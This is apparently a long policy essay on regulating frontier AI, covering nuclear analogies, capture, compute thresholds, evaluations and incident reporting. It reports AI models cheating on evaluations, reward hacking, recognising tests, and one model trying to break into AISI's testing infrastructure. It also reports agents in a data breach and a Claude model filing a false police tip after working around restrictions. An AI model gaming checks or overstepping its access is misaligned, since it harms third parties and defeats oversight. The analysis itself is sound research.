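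Congress is considering similar proposals. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing of models above 10^26 operations before deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But testing before deployment can come too late if a model causes harm during development, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

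### What these proposals borrow from nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators assess whether a reactor is safe before an accident happens. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear experience to AI. These works borrow several distinct practices, and the comparison fails at a different point for each.

| Nuclear practice | Proposed equivalent for AI | Where the comparison breaks down |
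|---|---|---|
| Operators must show that risks are below set limits | Developers prove safety before training or release | Models are opaque, and safety goals can be ambiguous |
| Governments control uranium and plutonium | Governments track and restrict advanced chips | Chips emit no radiation, and anyone can copy a model's weights once they are public |
| The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites | International inspectors check data centres | Software changes quickly, and the IAEA has itself struggled with enforcement |
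| A specialist national agency oversees reactors | A single agency tests and supervises models | Private companies control the technology and much of the information |

Control of chips carries over best of these. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and Hatz cites an analysis of nuclear treaties that concludes verifying an AI agreement might be manageable if inspectors focus on hardware. The requirement to prove safety carries over less well. A nuclear engineer can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has equivalent figures for the parts of a language model.

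Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

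A freeze on AI training could raise the same suspicion in China if American companies kept using stronger models they had already built. There is also no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade governments that the danger is real. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows which policies will not work and partly because governments once seriously discussed proposals as ambitious as the Baruch Plan. That precedent gives advocates of an AI treaty some support, even though the plan failed.

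### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's leaders obtain rules that protect them from competition. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but does not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

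Rules that apply to every company would burden small ones most. Compliance that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 20% at one that earns $100 million. But Amodei would exempt companies that are not at the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act would scale its audits to a company's revenue and resources, so most small companies would pay little or nothing.

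Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed only at frontier labs would let established companies write them and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam also calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei explains how to align AI but not the officials who could shut it down.

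Sacks's other concern is delay. He has called an approval system a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and warned that China would win while American models waited for tests. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quotes him as saying that loss of control and job losses are legitimate worries, but that companies have exaggerated them beyond the evidence. President Trump, more dismissive, has called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax".

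Sacks does not object to companies slowing down on their own. In a September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", since they set the frontier. He expects lawsuits and customers to punish unsafe products, so he sees no need for an approval system or an exemption from antitrust law. He also disputes METR's independence, alleging close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

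His charge is stronger against some parts of Amodei's plan than others. An agency that approves models could come to depend on the largest companies for staff and expertise, and might then make it harder for other companies to compete with them. But a leading company seeking protection probably wouldn't choose the 60-to-90-day wait, which would mainly delay whichever company had just made the largest advance and could give its competitors time to catch up.

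### Objections to many sets of state rules

Some businesses could accept regulation but don't want different rules in every state. The technology trade group CCIA, for example, has argued for a single set of national rules. A developer that operates across the country will soon have to meet different reporting deadlines in California and New York. If a third state defined an incident differently, the developer might have to investigate again to decide whether it had to report.

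In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) adds the democratic objection that when Congress does nothing, California legislators in effect make policy for 300 million Americans, most of whom cannot vote for them. Frazier wants Congress to let companies release new models and learn from small mistakes, and to stop states from enforcing laws that treat the slightest possibility of catastrophe as grounds for extreme precaution. Frazier also calls for developers and the businesses that deploy AI to share information, which leaves room for some form of transparency.

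The practical burden looks modest for now because California and New York share a definition of an incident, and a company that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one. But the rules may soon diverge. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

A national law would address this complaint but not Sacks's objections, which apply just as much to a federal agency. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Under Anthropic's June framework, Congress could override state laws only where it replaced them with federal safety rules at least as strong. A federal minimum would only partly help a company that wants certainty, because the company would still have to watch every state legislature.

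### Resilience and institutional reform first

A third group of critics takes AI's effects much more seriously than Sacks does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the models improve, and that this slower pace will determine how fast society changes.

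Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI discovers drugs quickly, clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how regulators could test drugs faster without making them less safe, and they don't see the delay as a reason to relax or to keep every existing rule. They criticize both AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics for treating the speed of AI progress as nearly the only thing that matters, and so paying little attention to the institutions that will have to cope with it.

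They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what controlling a few developers can achieve. They therefore want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to AI policy. A hospital that expects attackers to have a capable model can fix software flaws faster, keep backups offline and practise working without its computers. Those precautions help whether the attacker's model came from OpenAI, a Chinese company or a free download.

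Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity. In that case, for example, a licensing system that left three companies with all the strongest models would increase inequality to prevent a takeover that would not have happened anyway. They also made reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, which gives them a reason to support measurement and disclosure. Bommasani co-wrote the California report that recommended incident reporting.

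Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster at tasks with answers that are easy to check than at open-ended ones, and research is often open-ended. They are testing this view by checking whether AI agents can carry out AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which will give early evidence about whether recursive self-improvement is close.

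### How each side answers the other

Advocates of limits can tell Sacks that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and mid-November, according to Freedom Bunker. Lawsuits would not solve the problem either, since a large enough catastrophe would leave any developer unable to pay the damages.

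Advocates of hard limits reply to Kapoor and colleagues that slow adoption in hospitals and government offices does not slow a developer that uses its own model to build the next one. That work happens inside a single company, which can change its methods in weeks. Resilience, while a good response to a cyberattack, is also a poor one to a superintelligence that has already taken control, because it helps only if something is left to recover.

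The critics reasonably reply that limits can be irreversible too. A government that tracks chips and decides which research is legal acquires powers it may never give back. Delay also leads to deaths if it postpones new medicines. A limit on compute mostly gives officials more time, and if they spend it policing chips and neglect weak hospital systems, the public may end up no safer.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, try to satisfy both sides. They would restrict only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, choose measures worth having even if the danger never appears, and avoid creating a regulator that a few companies could capture. Their list starts with transparency about how far AI has automated AI research and includes resilience and methods for verifying future agreements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection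 might attract large majorities of both parties in Congress, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, but President Trump could veto a stronger bill.

The case for hard limits would be weaker if AI agents kept failing at open-ended research as models improved, or if fixes developed for weaker models kept working in much stronger ones. A long period without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence against it. In the example of ten generations with a 1% risk each, there is a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, so a clean record is likely even if the danger is serious. Scher and colleagues also expect the worst problems to appear last, which makes their view hard to refute before it is too late.

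Sacks's position would be weaker if a leading company judged its own model dangerous but carried on because a competitor had not stopped, or if new companies kept reaching the frontier after strict rules took effect. A sharp fall in the number of new companies reaching the frontier would support his position. The complaint about state laws would be much weaker if developers could satisfy every state with one set of documents and without delaying releases.

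Kapoor and colleagues' argument would be weakened most if AI agents passed the research tests they now fail, particularly if AI progress then sped up without much human direction. Their emphasis on resilience would also be harder to justify if attackers with capable models kept breaking into organisations that had already strengthened their defences.

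## Can AI risk be measured well enough to regulate?

Advocates of compute permits would treat training compute much as climate regulators treat carbon dioxide, measuring it at the data centre as emissions are measured at the chimney. Critics reply that computation is not harmful in itself, and that two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do and who uses them.

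Both sides can be right, because a regulator needs a quantity that it can count reliably and that rises and falls with the risk. A company's headcount is easy to count but indicates little about how dangerous its models are. Regulators care about the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, which nobody can measure.

Carbon dioxide passes both tests. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of the gas, so an inspector can check a power station's chimney meter against its fuel receipts. The gas also stays in the air long enough to mix around the world, so a tonne from Ohio does the same climate damage as a tonne from Poland. Soot fails the second test because a tonne released upwind of a city harms far more people than a tonne released at sea. If factories could trade soot permits tonne for tonne, pollution could move into the city while the total stayed the same.

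Regulators have four main candidates for an equivalent in AI: training compute, capability evaluations, counts of incidents, and measured rates of misbehaviour.

### Counting training compute

The company that operates the chips can check a developer's figure for training compute, but the total depends on what the developer includes. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, consider distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, an especially important loophole. Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the new model took 3 × 10^25. The new model's training alone is well below the 10^26 threshold in US state laws, but including the teacher's training brings the total to 2.3 × 10^26.

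DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model leaves out the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published accounting guidelines in 2024 that let developers leave out the training of such "teacher" models, but the European Commission's draft guidelines of 2025 counted it.

Developers could also stay below the threshold by splitting the work. One company might use 6 × 10^25 operations to train a half-finished model and publish it for free, and another might use 6 × 10^25 more to finish it. Casper and colleagues would generally exempt free public resources, partly because records of how people made them are often poor. They would treat formal partners as a single developer and suggest counting anything the same developer had released in the previous six months. Two companies with only an informal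 understanding could still avoid the threshold.

A further exemption would cover work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, so that safety work didn't push a developer over a threshold. Because developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work, Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that an auditor could check, and a separate threshold for cost. A developer would find it harder to stay below both the compute and cost thresholds, because data written by people is expensive but takes almost no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes much more compute.

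With rules like these, a regulator could probably tell a model trained with 10^25 operations from one trained with 10^26, which is enough for a threshold. A tax or permit scheme needs more precision, because every disputed item changes the bill. Someone other than the developer also has to check the result. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York, which suggests that many companies may decide a law doesn't apply to them if the decision is theirs alone.

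### Whether compute tracks the risk

Training compute does much worse on the second test. Bommasani and colleagues note that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute, and that training compute doesn't reflect how a developer releases a model or how widely people use it. For example, a model kept inside a laboratory has the same training compute as an identical one that anyone can download.

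Laws based on compute also reflect how developers were improving models when legislators drafted them. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, suited regulators because it required scarce chips and energy that governments could track, and its results were fairly predictable. By early 2025, developers were getting more of their gains from reasoning models. The EU's threshold covers the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thought regulators would have to stretch that wording quite far to cover these gains.

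A rule that counts training compute can include later training, but compute used when the model runs is a bigger problem. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a particular software flaw on each attempt, and a program can check automatically whether it has succeeded. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The user has made the model much more dangerous without increasing its training compute.

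*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which extra computation at the time of use lets a model trained with 10^24 operations reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations. Software that adds tools and lasting memory can also make a modest model into a capable agent. The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's revoked executive order do not cover computation at the time of use.

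Regulators could also try to count the computation used to run models. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and finds that major providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them. But these methods work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and checking individual requests would intrude on users' privacy. Total computation would also be a poor measure of danger. A homework helper with 500 million users would use much more than one attacker who spends a week looking for a way into a hospital's network.

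Bommasani and colleagues therefore conclude that compute thresholds work best as a first filter, to find developers that may need closer scrutiny. This is the right role for them because the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter only has to do some paperwork, and regulators can add other ways to catch a dangerous model that it misses. The EU's AI Act already does this, since its criteria for systemic risk include benchmark results and having at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold. A compute tax has no such backup. Compute is already a poor tax base, and falling training costs will also make a threshold out of date. Christoph's risk-weighted permits would depend on evaluations as well as compute.

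### Capability evaluations

Capability evaluations measure risk more directly. To assess the risk of cyberattacks, for example, testers can ask a model to break into simulated computer systems and see how far it gets, and other testers can repeat the exercise. But the final results come only after training, too late for duties that should apply during it, such as protecting the model's weights from theft.

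Scores can be too high because models cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model analysed broke the rules at least sometimes, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the system that ran the test. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure.

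AISI's staff read the records of a model's test runs before publishing a capability score, to check whether cheating inflated it. Suppose a model passes 60 tasks out of 100 and the reviewers find that it cheated on 15 of those 60. Its correct score is between 45 and 60, because it might have solved some of the 15 without cheating. If the law requires stronger safeguards at 50, the developer and the regulator can reasonably disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

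Scores can also be too low. The model with a 2% chance per attempt would succeed at least once about 18% of the time if testers allowed ten attempts, and almost every time if an attacker made 1,000. An evaluation standard would have to specify the number of attempts and the tools and time allowed, and officials would have to update it as attackers' resources grew.

Even an accurate evaluation score measures only a model's ability. Risk also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work. Evaluations can therefore justify stronger safeguards or closer inspection, but they are too uncertain to support a charge for each point scored.

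### Counts of incidents

Incidents are the measure closest to actual harm, since something has already gone wrong, but the count depends heavily on how hard people look. Suppose Developer A reports 40 incidents in a billion uses of its model and Developer B reports 5 in 50 million. B's reported rate is 100 per billion uses, two and a half times A's rate of 40. But if A detects 80% of its incidents and B detects only 10%, each actually had 50 incidents. B's true rate is then 1,000 per billion uses, twenty times A's rate of 50.

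A regulator that fined developers for each reported incident would fine developer A eight times as much as developer B. To compare the two fairly, it would need to know how much people use each model and what share of incidents each company detects. California and New York do not require incident reports to include either figure.

Public collections do not fill the gap. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine learning model to gather incidents from news coverage, so its totals partly reflect what journalists choose to cover. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some deception. The list is useful for learning how agents fail, but METR adds cases as it finds them, so a rise from 44 to 88 could mean that agents had become worse, that more people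 were using them or that METR had looked harder.

### Rates of misbehaviour

Testers can avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same opportunities to misbehave and counting how often each one does. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing such figures in December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which Gray Swan defines as cheating to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated, and averaged the results. It keeps the test items private so they do not end up in training data.

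The tracker and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report that the results vary widely. The right-hand column shows how many scenarios would produce each average if the model always cheated in those scenarios and never in the rest.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating | Equivalent number of scenarios out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
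| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for one or two unusual scenarios to explain, so a regulator could reasonably ask why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated so often. But a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds four percentage points to its average, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. If the law set a limit of 4%, replacing one scenario could decide whether Anthropic complied.

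The average also gives all cheating equal weight, so a run in which an agent skips a tedious check counts as much as one in which it breaks into another computer. It doesn't show how often agents have the chance to cheat at work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that agents get such chances many times a day, so even a small rate adds up. If agents running on one model had a million such chances a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 dishonest actions a day. Whether any of them mattered would depend on the work the agents were doing.

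Rankings also change with the hazard. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. A regulator that wanted one risk figure for each model would have to decide how to weigh cheating against vulnerability to attackers, a choice that testing cannot settle.

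Rates from different tests are not comparable either. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that o3, an older OpenAI model, cheated in 0.7% of runs across one set of tasks. That is slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Gray Swan's test, but the tasks were different, so it doesn't show that o3 was more honest. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some attempts.

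How often a model cheats also depends on its environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that graded them. Simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by about 88% without making the models worse at honest work. With a reduction that large, a model that cheated in 10% of runs would cheat in about 1.2%, with no change to the model itself. Companies that use agents can make similar changes to their own systems. A regulatory limit on cheating is meaningless unless it also specifies the environment.

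### When the measured party can anticipate the test

Once a measurement affects what a company may sell or how much it pays, the company has a reason to behave differently while being measured. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. American regulators tested cars in laboratories, running each one on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

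The laboratory's instruments were accurate, so better ones would not have exposed the deception. It came to light after researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

A measured party can also exploit a test without hidden software. Many American air monitors collect soot and dust on only one day in six, because daily operation costs about twice as much, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to estimate daily pollution around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was about the same on all the unmonitored days, and on average 1.6% higher than on monitored days.

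The gap was largest when a bad reading would have harmed a county most. It exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the level of the annual legal standard, and it almost disappeared when the air had recently been clean. A county that fails the standard faces stricter factory permits and can lose federal highway money.

Weather is an unlikely explanation because it does not follow a six-day cycle. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared after officials closed a one-in-six-day monitor. Local governments probably played a part. They were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on days when the monitors were running.

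The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found a similar problem at other types of site. From 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that ran one day in three, and about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. Zou had found no significant gap at the one-in-three-day sites, and the investigators' result for the one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive, so the size and location of the effect remain uncertain. The investigators did not accuse any particular site of cheating. They recommended restricting access to the schedule and regularly checking the monitors against other measurements, such as satellite data, and the EPA agreed.

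AI developers have similar opportunities. A developer can train a model for a known benchmark or, if it knows the date of a test, prepare a more cautious version of the model for it. Models can also recognise evaluations, and the November 2026 system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported more signs of this.

Private test items, such as Gray Swan's, make it harder to train a model for a specific test. Unannounced tests on the version customers use would make it harder to prepare a special version for testing. The closest equivalent to Zou's satellite would be an independent check of a random sample of the model's ordinary work, with users' names and private details removed. If a model cheated in 1% of official tests and 6% of sampled work of the same kind, the regulator would know not to trust the test, even without knowing who or what caused the difference.

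Regulators also need a rule for missing data. Zou told Resources that if too much of a power plant's data is missing, the American trading programme for sulphur dioxide fills the gaps with the plant's highest recent reading. Plants therefore have a strong reason to keep their monitors running. An AI regulator could likewise assume the worst about lost logs. If a developer handed over 900 of 1,000 test records and nine showed cheating, the cheating rate would appear to be 1%. Counting the missing 100 as cheating would raise the rate to 10.9%, which would probably lead the developer to take better care of its logs.

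### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be that a metric predicts later incidents. Researchers could record the cheating scores of 20 models on the day of their release, then have independent reviewers examine random samples of each model's work over the following year, using the same definition of an incident for all of them. If models with high scores caused ten times as many incidents per million tasks as models with low scores, the score would be worth regulating, provided it also predicted incidents better than training compute, which is easier to measure.

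The samples would have to be large. If one task in 100,000 led to a serious incident, reviewers would expect to find only about ten incidents in a million tasks. With that sample, they could distinguish the model from one with ten times the incident rate, but not from one whose rate was 20% higher. A scheme that charged developers according to small differences in risk would therefore need far more data than one that selected the worst models for inspection.

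Gray Swan argues that when a model cheats on low-stakes tasks, it is a sign of larger problems where the stakes are higher. A study like this could test that claim for ordinary incidents but not for catastrophes, because there would be none to count. A metric that predicted incidents such as deleted files might not predict a loss of control.

A successful metric would also need retesting after it became law. Casper and colleagues quote Jón Danielsson's warning that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes". Regulators could check for this by keeping a second set of tests that never affected a developer's obligations. If scores on the official tests improved each year while scores on the second set and the rate of incidents stayed the same, developers would have learned to pass the official tests without making their models safer.

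## Do developers report what regulators need to know?

A good measure of risk is of little use if the company measuring it reports the wrong figures or none. A company may fail to notice an incident, notice it but not report it, or report something false.

Suppose a developer's models cause 100 incidents in a year. Its monitoring picks up 60, its managers report half of those, and four reports in five are accurate, so the regulator gets a true account of 24. If heavier fines made the managers report everything they knew about, the figure would rise to 48. The regulator would still not learn about the 40 incidents the company had not noticed.

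### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on false reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and sends the results to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

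But the plants chose their auditors and paid them suspiciously little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported.

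With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
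4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

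Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the readings just below the limit, where a plant looks legal but not unusually clean, when only 19% belonged there. Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings falsely reported compliance. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

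Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because their owners had the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

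The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment would work without repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus. Under either system, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues concede that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

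### Reports that never arrive

Most drug side effects are never reported to a regulator, even though doctors have much less reason to lie about them than an auditor has to lie about a factory that pays him. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many reactions went unreported. The median was 94% overall and 85% for specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

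The studies used very different methods, so the 94% is not a reliable estimate for AI. The figure also combines two failures, since some doctors don't connect the symptom with the drug, while others do but don't report it. Drug regulators can work with a low reporting rate because so many people take the same medicine. If a drug harms 1,000 patients and doctors report 6% of the cases, the regulator has 60 reports and may spot the pattern. But if an AI developer had three serious incidents in a year and each had a 6% chance of reaching the regulator, the regulator would have an 83% chance of hearing about none of them.

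Requiring companies to report an activity can change their behaviour even when no rule limits the activity. Since 2010 the EPA has required most large American sources of greenhouse gases to report their emissions, and it publishes the figures. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power plants subject to the rule cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by about 7%. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found a similar fall of about 8% across reporting facilities, and evidence that managers were comparing their figures with other facilities'.

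But Yang and colleagues also found that companies with both reporting and non-reporting plants moved some emissions to the plants that didn't report. An AI developer could likewise move risky tests to a contractor or country whose incidents don't have to be reported. Power plants are also an easy case for reporting, because many already had meters in their chimneys.

Without a legal duty, companies rarely explain their AI failures in public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of 962 incidents drawn mostly from news coverage. In 2023, the database's editors began recording whether whoever built or ran the system had publicly acknowledged the incident, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then have such a response. The editors probably miss some responses. Still, being publicly identified didn't seem to make companies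 much more likely to respond, since many incidents at major technology companies drew few or no formal responses.

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The incidents of 2026 are therefore the first real evidence of how these requirements work.

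### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about its July breach. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On July 31, European Commission officials told reporters that the Commission had learned of OpenAI's role privately before OpenAI made it public, The Indian Express reported.

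Anthropic disclosed its first set of incidents on July 30, after reviewing about 141,000 evaluation runs. Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test environments were supposed to be closed, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* traces the mistake to Irregular, which ran tests for Anthropic. Anthropic told the Commission before the public.

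If each of the three incidents happened in a single run, the rate was one in 47,000 runs. Someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. When incidents are this rare, requiring developers to report the ones they know about achieves little unless they must also search their records.

In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude acting on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Had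 the tip been more believable, detectives could have questioned an innocent person in that time.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | Anthropic: false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How it came to light** | Hugging Face announced a breach, then OpenAI identified its models | Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs | Anthropic investigated its evaluations and internal use |
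| **Who learned of it, and when** | The Commission heard of OpenAI's role before the public did on July 21 | The Commission, then the public on July 30 | The police about two months later; the public on October 9 |
| **California's SB 53** | Below the reporting threshold, according to officials | No reported death or injury, which most categories require | No reported death or injury |
| **EU AI Act** | Applies, according to a Commission official, but some lawyers disagree | The Commission has asked for details | Would depend on an effect in the EU |

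These cases show more about what companies notice than about how honest they are. OpenAI had little chance of keeping the breach secret after Hugging Face found and publicised it. Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence of candour, because the company found the incidents in its own records. But a list of disclosures can't include incidents that a company found and kept to itself.

To estimate how many incidents developers don't report, regulators could borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, while victims, journalists and researchers independently find 15, 6 of which are also on the developers' list. Developers therefore reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 50. The real total would probably be higher, because dramatic incidents are more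 likely to end up on both lists and outsiders would seldom find incidents that never left a developer's network.

### Whether the law required the reports

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's wording strongly supports that conclusion. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control both require death or injury, and nobody was killed or injured. No catastrophe had occurred either. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Breaking into another company's computers is not a separate category. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047.

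European law is less clear. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes Article 55, which requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. Because providers must keep track of incidents, one that never looks for them could break the law even if it reports everything it knows. The Commission's reporting template says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The definition of a serious incident also covers harm that an incident causes indirectly, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide.

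The dispute is whether any of this applies to a model under test. The Act has exemptions for research and development before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think these exemptions cover the incidents. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) likewise suggests that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report.

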